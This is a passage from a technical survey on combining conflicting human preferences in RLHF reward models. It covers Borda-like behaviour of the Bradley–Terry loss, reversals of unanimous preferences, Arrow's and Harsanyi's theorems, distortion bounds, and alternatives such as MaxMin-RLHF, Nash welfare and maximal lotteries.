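In one of their examples, the possible responses form a square, and the candidates are at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth candidate close to one of the two heavier ones reduces that candidate's weight to 0.025 and gives the new one 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, up only slightly from 0.375, and the other two weights change little. In the example with 100 people, suppose the nine versions of A share a weight of one third, and B and C get a third each. B leads again, by 0.65 to 0.53, if comparing a response with itself counts as a tie.

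Procaccia and colleagues also tried both losses on text. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and played three types of annotator, each with different preferences for food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art with the standard loss, but hardly changed the scores with the weighted loss. The researchers built this case to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often near-copies distort real training. They note that ordinary answers to the prompt might not divide so neatly by topic.

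The repair requires someone to choose a measure of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and used the distance between embeddings. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may be very close, although one is safe and the other dangerous. The guarantee assumes that people's preferences change only gradually with distance, which would be false for that pair. A strange response far from all the others would also get a large weight, however few people would want to read it. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with the problem of deciding when two responses count as close.

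### When everyone agrees but the reward does not

Borda's rule at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to y′, then y gets the higher Borda score. Anyone who prefers y′ to some third response also prefers y to it, so y does at least as well as y′ against every other response, and it also wins the direct comparison. In the example, everyone prefers B to C, and B scores higher.

This guarantee can fail when responses no longer have independent scores. A real reward model calculates every score from the same parameters, since otherwise it couldn't score a response it hadn't seen. The simplest such model uses a linear reward, a weighted sum of a response's features.

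A linear reward can't represent some rankings, so its failure to learn them is unsurprising. For example, if the only feature is length, the reward can favour long responses or short ones but never those of medium length, even if everyone likes medium length best.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the reward that minimises the loss can rank a response below another that everyone likes less. This holds for a wide class of convex losses, including the logistic loss, even when a linear reward can express each individual's ranking. In that case, any one person's own weights would respect all the unanimous preferences.

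Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with an example that needs only one person. Suppose this person's utility is half of feature 1 plus all of feature 2, and there are three responses:

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Person's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
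| F | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, which limits their size. Two of the three comparisons involve D, which differs from the other responses mainly in feature 1. E and F are so similar that their comparison adds nearly the same amount to the loss whichever one the reward ranks higher. The loss is therefore lowest when almost all the weight is on feature 1 (the best weights are about 1.00 and 0.06), which ranks E above F even though the person prefers F.

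Without the limit, training could keep increasing the weights until they fitted all three comparisons. But when people disagree, the loss itself limits the weights. Widening the gap in reward between two disputed responses reduces the loss for the people on one side and increases it for those on the other, so very large weights increase the total loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget. Comparisons that are common, or between very different responses, have the most influence on how training sets the weights within it, while a unanimous preference between two similar responses may have almost none.

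In Ge and colleagues' proof, as in this example, the two responses in the reversed pair are very close together in feature space. The mistake would often be harmless, since the responses would be nearly interchangeable. It would matter if the features didn't capture an important difference, such as the dose in a medical answer.

Taking majority labels first doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule for choosing a linear reward must sometimes violate unanimity if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair. (Other rules can guarantee unanimity, but they use more information or add explicit constraints.)

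### Richer models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the reward model more flexible doesn't solve the problem by itself. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct an example with only two features and three people in which the loss reverses a unanimous preference. The example needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, provided the parameters stay within certain limits.

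They suspect the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind language models, but haven't proved it. All these results also assume fixed features, whereas developers often train a reward model's features along with the rest of it.

Changing the data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, as long as at least two people have different preferences. Even coverage isn't enough if the lengths vary with direction. Developers can equalise the lengths with a simple rescaling, but they may need to reweight comparisons or collect new ones to cover the directions evenly.

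Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training based on written principles than with annotators, and they treat each principle as a voter. Complete agreement may seem too rare among annotators to matter, but principles can easily agree, since one response can be both more helpful and less toxic than another. Few developers would accept a reward that scored that response lower.

### How often it happens

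*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured reversals on real preferences. The data came from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 cases, five people had ranked four statements on a topic. The researchers repeatedly drew 500 cases, each time fitting a linear reward to the 768-feature embeddings of the 2,000 statements.

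| Way of fitting the linear reward | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Method designed to avoid reversals | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The second column is hard to interpret as a failure rate because the standard loss can overrule a majority even when each response can be scored freely, as it does when it puts B above A. But Borda's rule never reverses a unanimous preference, so the 2.24% reflects the restriction to a linear reward. The reported percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs in these small groups were unanimous, so the standard reward reversed a unanimous preference in roughly one of every 180 pairs.

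The other method also produced a linear reward, so most of the reversals were avoidable with the same features. In tests with simulated voters, its advantage grew as people's rankings became more varied. However, Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the same preferences they used for fitting. With 768 weights to adjust, a method that targets reversals directly may partly memorise the data, so its advantage on new statements could be smaller.

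## Limits on merging conflicting preferences into one score

Better fitting methods can avoid many of the reversals that a linear reward produces, but they can't remove conflicts between the people whose preferences went into the reward. Since the 1950s, economists have studied which desirable properties any merged ranking or score must lack when people disagree, and several of their results apply to reward models.

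### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take everybody's ranking of some options and return one ranking for the group. He set five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives an answer whatever rankings people have.
- **Consistency.** The group's ranking covers every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
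- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, not on where anyone puts C.
- **No dictator.** There is no single person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are three or more options. Borda's rule, which the standard training loss follows in the ideal case, violates independence. In the earlier example of 100 people, B ranks above A only because C is among the candidates. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies independence, but the majorities can form a cycle.

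The outcome may then depend entirely on the rule, as an example from Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, shows. Twenty-three voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Borda's rule picks C, one point ahead of B. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then picks A. The ranked-pairs rule ignores A's one-vote win over B, the narrowest majority in the cycle, and picks B.

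### Does this rule out aligning AI with everyone?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model with RLHF while treating all annotators equally. Two companies could hire annotators with the same preferences and still produce different models, so Mishra wants developers to publish the rule they use. Mishra's larger conclusion, that RLHF can't align a model with everybody, relies on Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights.

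Sen's example concerns a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may decide what to read, the prude declines the book and the libertine reads it. Respecting both people's rights therefore leads to an outcome that both consider worse than the prude reading it.

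Sen proved that some combinations of preferences create this conflict under any rule. This is a weaker result than Mishra's claim that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. In Sen's example, the conflict arises because each person cares what the other reads. Mishra's example, in which two annotators rank three statements about a political party, doesn't produce the conflict, because respecting their rights selects a statement that one of them likes best.

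Developers can avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. Conitzer and colleagues say the general lesson for rankings is to weaken independence, the requirement that the group's ordering of responses A and B not depend on where people rank a third response, C. The choice of candidate responses then affects the result, but where people rank C carries some information about how strongly they prefer A or B. Someone who ranks several responses between A and B probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other.

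Preferences may also follow a pattern that prevents cycles. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes among an odd number of such people give a consistent ranking, with the median person's ideal at the top. However, developers can't choose what preferences people have, and responses usually differ in more than one way.

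Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must produce a ranking, but a language model can choose responses without one. It can vary its responses, so if three responses form a balanced cycle, it can give each a third of the time. Conitzer and colleagues think varying the response may also be fairer on controversial questions, where any single answer leaves something out.

The most important way to avoid Arrow's result is to use more information than rankings. If the group ranks responses by average utility, its order of A and B depends only on people's utilities for those two. The ranking has no cycles, respects unanimity and has no dictator. But averaging requires a common scale for everyone's utilities. Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when we know how strongly each person feels but can't compare one person's feelings with another's.

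### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), and that the group's preferences do too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

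V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

The constant c doesn't affect the ranking, and the same weights apply in every situation. Pitis (2023) explains in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the theorem therefore supports the common practice of combining several people's rewards in a weighted sum.

The axioms don't determine the weights, or the zero and unit of each person's utility scale. In the earlier robotaxi example, equal weights favour fast routing by 0.60 to 0.55. Doubling every resident's utilities would describe the same preferences, but quiet routing would then win by 0.80 to 0.75. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this problem, because it removes differences in how much each person has at stake.

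The premises can also be disputed. Suppose two people need the same indivisible thing and would benefit equally from it. With equal weights, giving it to either person is exactly as good as tossing a coin. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. Anyone who agrees has to reject the independence axiom for groups, even if it is reasonable for individuals. Welfare measures that give priority to the worst-off add up a curved function of each person's utility, so they conflict with Harsanyi's axioms in a similar way.

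Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes, and it fails if they don't. Pitis suggests that the AI system could apply its own probabilities to everyone's preferences. This might serve people better when the system is well informed, but it overrides their own expectations about what will happen.

### The case for social choice

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory despite these obstacles. Training already combines preferences by some rule, so choosing that rule deliberately could make the result fairer and more widely accepted. On factual questions, asking a more varied group may also make the result more accurate.

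The theory can show when a general obstacle doesn't apply. One such obstacle is that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to lie. Suppose two people rate a response 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If developers take the average, the third person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by answering 0, but the median is 6 either way. When people only want the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating, lying never helps them under the median.

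But the theory doesn't determine which properties matter. Conitzer and colleagues point out that protection against people voting through several accounts is important online but irrelevant to a show of hands. They also ask whether everyone's feedback should count equally in AI development, as votes do in a democracy, or whether feedback from experienced evaluators should count more.

### What comparisons leave out

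Averaging utilities avoids Arrow's theorem only if developers know the utilities. Comparisons don't record them. Take the 100 people again, 55 of whom rank A over B over C, while 45 rank B over C over A. Their utilities might be:

| Response | 55 people | 45 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | **0.945** |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

They might equally be:

| Response | 55 people | 45 people | Average |
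|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | **0.91** |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.505 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

If people always choose the response they prefer, both populations produce the same comparisons, so developers cannot tell them apart by collecting more. Yet B is much better on average in the first population, and A in the second. The standard training loss gives B the highest reward in both cases and majority voting picks A in both, so each rule is right for only one population.

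Real choices are noisy, and the noise gives some information about how strong preferences are. But as the earlier example of a 32% minority showed, average utility can still be hidden, because the S-shaped curve in the Bradley–Terry model compresses large gaps. Suppose η = 5, 20% of people prefer y to y′ by 1, and 80% prefer y′ to y by 0.1. The minority choose y 99.3% of the time, which is 49.3 points above an even split, and the majority choose y′ 62.2% of the time, which is 12.2 points above. A preference ten times as strong has only about four times the effect. Since the majority is four times as large, the two effects nearly cancel, and people choose y in 50.1% of comparisons, even though its average utility is higher by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12.

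Halpern and colleagues note that some version of this problem arises with any curve that isn't a straight line.

### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a method's distortion. They put all utilities between 0 and 1, allow unlimited comparisons, and take the worst case, over all populations, of

(the best achievable average utility) / (the average utility that the method delivers).

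A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If the two tables above were the only possible populations, always giving B would have a distortion of 0.91/0.505 ≈ 1.80, and always giving A would have 0.945/0.55 ≈ 1.72. Giving A and B half the time each would reduce the distortion to 1.29, because that policy does fairly well in both populations.

When each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

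(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This bound is close to η/2 for large η, and it is 2.53 at η = 5. If people choose their worst response over their best 1% of the time, η is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

The proof extends the example of the 20% minority and the 80% majority. Suppose there are 1,000 responses. The minority gives y a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the majority gives y a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. Comparisons between y and any other response split almost evenly, and slightly changing the group sizes makes the split exact. Comparisons that don't involve y also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent between the other responses. The data therefore don't distinguish y from the other 999 responses, so any method has to guess. It will nearly always pick a response with an average utility of about 0.08, when y would have given about 0.2,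 a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio approaches 2.53 as the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero and the minority shrinks to keep the split even.

More reliable annotators make this bound worse, because perfectly reliable choices reveal only the order of people's preferences. At very low η, the curve is almost straight over the relevant range and the bound approaches 1, but choices are so noisy that developers would need far more comparisons to detect any pattern. Asking each person more than one question could also help, but RLHF doesn't use the extra information. Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies to RLHF however many comparisons each person makes.

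### How RLHF compares with the best possible

At least one method achieves the lower bound exactly. RLHF does worse, by an amount that depends on the drift penalty and on which responses people compare:

| Setting | RLHF's distortion |
|---|---|
| No drift penalty | At least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the lower bound (6.4 at η = 5) |
| Limited drift, with each response in a pair drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with η |
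| Limited drift, with pairs chosen in any way | Can be arbitrarily large at any η |
| Limited drift, with comparisons drawn from the starting model's own responses | Roughly proportional to η |

Keeping a policy close to its starting model can hurt because the reward may be accurate for responses the policy rarely gives and wrong for those it has to choose between. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. At η = 5, suppose that 97% of people assign a utility of 0.2 to *a*, 0 to *b* and 1 to *c*, while the other 3% assign 1 to *b* and 0 to the others. Response *c* appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as either of the others, so *a* and *b* are mostly compared with *c* and usually lose. But *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does (3.6% of the time against 3.2%) because the 3% strongly prefer it, so *b* gets a higher reward than *a*.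 If the starting model almost never gives *c*, a policy that must stay close to it can only choose between *a* and *b*. It learns to give *b*, whose average utility is 0.03, instead of *a*, whose average utility is 0.194.

The table's last row comes from *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, in which Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to this mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to η times B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. A hundredfold difference in how often a response appears would correspond to a B of only about 4.6. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. This is more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses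 than for those who reuse data from other models.

The bounds also matter outside training. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked language model could, in the worst case, be about η times less useful on average than another on the leaderboard.

These results don't show what usually happens. The lower bound depends on a case where a small group cares intensely about one response, everyone else is nearly indifferent, and nothing in the data identifies that response. Ratios can also make a small difference look large when utilities are close to zero. The difference between 0.2 and 0.08 is a ratio of 2.5, but the same difference between 0.7 and 0.58 is a ratio of only 1.2.

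*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. Training used one simulated comparison per person, and evaluation used held-out ratings. When everyone received the same mix of coffees, chosen by a method that achieves the lower bound, average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.28. Letting the mix differ between groups reduced it to 1.08. The paper also proves that distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite, provided the policy is allowed to move far enough from its starting point to give them that favourite. Coffee is an easy case, with few options and low stakes, but the result suggests that typical losses can be much smaller than the worst case.

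### Cycles that no score can fit

The majority preferences that developers observe can form a cycle, even though average utilities cannot. In the simplest case, two-thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two-thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two-thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. To predict a two-thirds majority, a reward function must score the preferred response log 2, or about 0.69 points, above the other. The three gaps around the cycle would then add up to 2.08, so y₁ would have to score 2.08 points more than itself. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for each pair instead of the two-thirds majority.

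If people ranked three options at random, about 9% of large groups would have a majority cycle, and the share approaches 100% as the number of options grows. Real preferences are more alike than random ones, so cycles are probably rarer in practice. But language models can generate many options, which could make cycles more common.

Whether a cycle shows up also depends on the features that the reward model uses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives an example in which a model's only feature is the same for y₁ and y₃, so the model has to score them equally and can't learn that people prefer y₃. Adding a feature that separates them exposes the cycle. The paper divides the reward's excess loss into a part caused by information that the features discard and a part caused by disagreement that no score can fit. In experiments with synthetic data, ratings of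 jokes and rankings of sushi, richer features reduced the first part but increased the second.

The total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The rise beyond that point must come from how the researchers fitted or restricted their rewards. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, adding features would never raise the total, because a reward with more features can always be made to match the simpler one by leaving the extra features unused. The result therefore doesn't show that developers should hide disagreements by using cruder features.

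### When people discount the future differently

Even a weighted sum of consistent preferences can go wrong over time. Pitis gives an example with two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each later day counts half as much as the one before. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each later day counts 90% as much. Adding the two objectives with equal weights gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value |
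|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same calculation applies tomorrow, so the system plays again and puts off work forever, which is the worst plan in the table. A household robot that serves one patient person and one impatient person could have the same problem.

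Pitis proves that if people may discount the future at different rates, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can always satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, give everyone some influence and keep the system to its plans, whatever weights it uses. The solution is to make the weights depend on history: after every step, each objective's weight is multiplied by that objective's discount factor. After a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is then worth 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 2.70, so the system keeps to its plan. The system has to store only one extra number per objective.

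This solution favours patient preferences. After ten days, the weight on work is more than 350 times the weight on play. It also lets the first day's preferences govern all later days, even if people change their minds. Pitis therefore proposes gradually reducing the influence of past weights. In a version of the example where tastes shift towards occasional play over the first ten days, a slow reduction eventually let the system adapt. Measured by the first day's preferences, the plan's value fell only from 3.200 to 3.198.

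## Choosing a different rule for combining preferences

No rule for combining preferences has every desirable property, so developers have to decide which properties to give up. The standard training loss ranks responses by Borda score, even if developers didn't intend to use that rule. The alternatives differ mainly in the information they require. Some maximise a measure of welfare and need each group's utilities, while others need only the share of people who prefer one response to another.

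Take the 100 people again, who split 55 to 45 between the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A. In the first of the two populations described earlier, the groups value A at 1 and 0, and B at 0.9 and 1. In the second, they value A at 1 and 0.8, and B at 0.1 and 1. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, the rules give these results:

| Rule | What it looks for | First population | Second population |
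|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | The most wins against a random rival | B | B |
| Average utility | The highest average | B (0.945) | A (0.91) |
| Worst-off group | The highest utility for the group served worst | B (0.9) | A (0.8) |
| Nash welfare | The highest product of everyone's utilities | B | A |
| Maximal lottery | A response, or a mix of them, that no rival beats on average | A | A |
| Copeland's and Kemeny's rules | The most head-to-head wins, or the fewest disagreements | A | A |

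The three welfare rules adapt to the population because they start from the utilities, which these comparisons don't reveal.

### Average utility

Developers can maximise average utility by recording which group each annotator belongs to, fitting a reward model for each group, and training one policy on the weighted sum of the rewards. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show why the group labels matter. Suppose half the population values three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model can't distinguish between the responses. With labels, developers can recover both sets of utilities and choose a rule for combining them.

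Adding a constant to all of a group's utilities wouldn't change its choices, so its comparisons don't determine that constant. The constant doesn't affect how the average ranks responses, because it adds the same amount to each one. But the ranking can depend on choice sharpness, η, which measures how reliably a group's members choose the response with higher utility. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores are the group's utilities multiplied by η, so halving a group's η halves its influence on the average.

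Other kinds of feedback could reveal average utility without labels. Gölz and colleagues cite Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia's observation that if each person voted for a response with a probability equal to its utility to them, the vote count would be an unbiased estimate of total utility. Pairwise choices don't work this way because their probabilities follow an S-shaped curve.

Maximizing the average reflects a value judgment that large enough gains for some people justify losses for others. Gölz and colleagues call a high average a minimal requirement, which leaves room for other requirements. Developers may not need to train a new policy for each set of weights they try, since *MPO* (2025) combines existing policies for different preferences.

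### The worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed judging a policy by the group it serves worst. Their objective is to maximise

(the lowest, over all groups g, of the average of r_g(x, y)) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r_g is the reward model for group g. The method doesn't need group labels. Developers choose the number of groups in advance, start with a reward model for each, and repeat two steps:

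1. Assign each person to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons from the people assigned to it.

This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to find hidden groups in data. Policy training begins once the groups stop changing. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

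In a small experiment, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured film reviews with a positive tone, and 20% favoured short ones. Standard RLHF made GPT-2 write positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both positive and short.

In a larger experiment with Tulu2-7B, an open language model, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups with different preferences. By the fourth round, the grouping step had assigned every annotator to the correct group. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Policies trained with a single reward model on such unbalanced data beat the starting model in only 45–46% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences, while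 MaxMin-RLHF's policies won 56–60% of them.

That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the method's reward models were trained on equal numbers of people from each group. Standard policies trained on equally balanced data did nearly as well. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over them for the second group was 8 percentage points on one dataset and 2 to 3 on the other two. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that unbalanced data harm a minority than that the worst-off rule protects one.

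*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF with minorities of different sizes. The smaller the minority, the worse its results, and it had to make up about 20% of the data to get results close to the majority's. This is likely because a small group supplies little data for training its reward model, and giving that model priority doesn't make it accurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* therefore has the groups' reward models share a learned representation. *APPA* (2026) raises a different objection, that each MaxMin-RLHF update uses only the worst-off group's reward. It gives every group a weight and adjusts the weights during training, and it reports that this improves both the average and the worst-off group's results.

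A very small group can also determine what this rule chooses. In the earlier robotaxi example, it would choose quiet routing, which gives residents a utility of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Suppose a few people live beside a junction that is unpleasant either way, and their utility is 0.20 under fast routing and 0.18 under quiet routing. The rule then chooses fast routing, which raises their utility by 0.02 but lowers every other resident's by 0.2. An error of 0.03 in measuring the small group's utility could reverse the decision.

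Supporters can reply that an average is most likely to neglect small groups. This is a good reason to protect people with a serious grievance, but it doesn't justify letting measurement error determine the result. Developers can require a minimum sample from each group, or use a milder priority that still counts gains to others.

Comparisons also can't show which group is worst off, because the unknown constant in a group's rewards can move it from last place to first. Developers need a common reference point, such as each group's score for the starting model. The rule then maximises the smallest improvement over that point, which may favour a group that was already well served.

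### Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies everyone's utilities together. It takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, whose 1950 solution to bargaining problems maximises the product of the parties' gains. It usually falls between the average and the worst-off rule. Suppose the robotaxi company could also drive slowly on the main roads, and that passengers and residents are equally numerous:

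| Routing | Passengers | Residents | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Quiet | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.30** | 0.50 |
| Quiet and slow | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.28 | **0.52** |

Each rule selects a different option. The product favours options with broad approval, because a very low utility for one group greatly lowers the product, but gains to groups that are doing well still raise it.

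Maximising the sum of the logarithms (the earlier measure J at ρ = 0) is easier in training and gives the same ranking. A small gain in a group's utility then counts in inverse proportion to that group's current utility, so a group at 0.3 has three times the weight of an equally large group at 0.9.

Nash welfare is useful when groups' utility scales aren't comparable. Doubling every resident's utility doubles all three products, so quiet routing still wins, whereas the same change would alter the winner under the average. But moving the zero point can change the winner under Nash welfare. Adding 1 to everyone's utility puts fast routing ahead, by 1.9 × 1.3 = 2.47 to 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.40. Preference comparisons don't determine the zero point, so developers again need to choose a reference.

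In Zhong and colleagues' example of two opposed halves, all three responses have an average utility of 0.5, but the product of the two halves' utilities is 0.25 for the compromise and 0 for the two extreme responses. The compromise therefore scores highest under Nash welfare, and also under the worst-off rule. But tossing a coin between the extreme responses also gives each half an expected utility of 0.5, so it ties with the compromise if developers apply either rule to a policy's expected utilities. To guarantee the compromise, they would have to apply the rule to each response separately.

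Zhong and colleagues evaluate each policy under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. They prove limits on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best policy under average utility, Nash welfare or the worst-off rule. The proofs assume that developers know which group each person belongs to and that everyone answers honestly. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge later research showing that such methods can give people a reason to lie.

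*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a way to apply Nash's idea to individual training steps. For each objective, the algorithm calculates the direction in which changing the policy would help most. It then weights the objectives so that

(an objective's weight) × (the progress it makes from the combined step) ≈ 1.

An objective that would otherwise make little progress gets a larger weight. If two objectives have gradients at right angles and one gradient is four times as large, its weight is a quarter of the other's, so both have equal effect. This method requires a separate gradient for every objective, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. It also divides progress among the objectives at each step, which doesn't guarantee the highest product of utilities at the end.

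### Maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries use majority votes but allow the policy to vary its responses. They are defined by a game in which two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. A maximal lottery is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that at least one always exists.

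If one response beats each of the others in a majority vote, the lottery always picks that response. A beats both rivals by 55% to 45%, so A gets all the probability. The rule doesn't assign probability in proportion to support, so the 45 people who prefer B never see it.

The lottery mixes responses when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities, where y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, it gives each response one-third of the time. If an opponent always gives y₁, it ties against y₁, wins two-thirds of the time against y₂ and wins one-third of the time against y₃, for an average win rate of 50%.

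In an uneven three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier election with 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. The lottery therefore gives A a share of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Borda's rule picked C, the response the lottery is least likely to pick.

For a short list of responses, a computer can find the lottery efficiently with linear programming, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains. Language models have too many possible responses for this, so Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a training method that approaches the same solution:

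1. Fit a preference model that reads two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. A language model that developers have asked to compare answers can serve as a starting point.
2. Have the policy answer a prompt, and have an opponent answer it too.
3. Reward the policy's answer with its predicted chance of winning, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
4. Update the policy and repeat.

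A policy that trains only against its latest version may keep switching to whatever beats its current strategy, and so cycle indefinitely. Some older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing many copies of a large model takes a lot of storage. Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses an opponent partway between the current policy and the starting model. They prove that after T steps the policy's divergence from the solution is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). At λ = 0.1, that guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof treats the policy as a table of probabilities that training can adjust freely, so it doesn't directly cover neural networks. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies more realistic policies, finds that plain self-play may be unstable, and proposes a more stable version.

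The method doesn't need group labels, but training takes more compute because each comparison requires an opponent to generate a second response and a preference model that takes both responses as input.

Munos and colleagues tested it on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Their best version beat a standard RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for plain self-play and 14.8% for a policy trained only against the starting model. They warn that the experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because the two used different learned models and the settings weren't closely tuned.

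### Why lotteries have the best guarantee

The theoretical case for lotteries is stronger. Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries achieve the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. Their proof replaces the S-shaped curve with straight lines.

Let y* be the response with the highest average utility. Suppose a person has a utility of a for the lottery's response and b for y*, both between 0 and 1. The chance that this person chooses the lottery's response is at most

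½ + (η/4)a − (σ(η) − ½)b.

The first coefficient is the curve's steepest slope. The second is the slope of a straight line from the curve's midpoint to its value when the utilities differ by 1. Now average over everyone and over the lottery's responses. The lottery wins at least half the time against y*, so

(η/4) × (the lottery's average utility) ≥ (σ(η) − ½) × (y*'s average utility).

The distortion is therefore at most (η/4)/(σ(η) − ½), which equals the lower bound. At η = 5 it is 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53.

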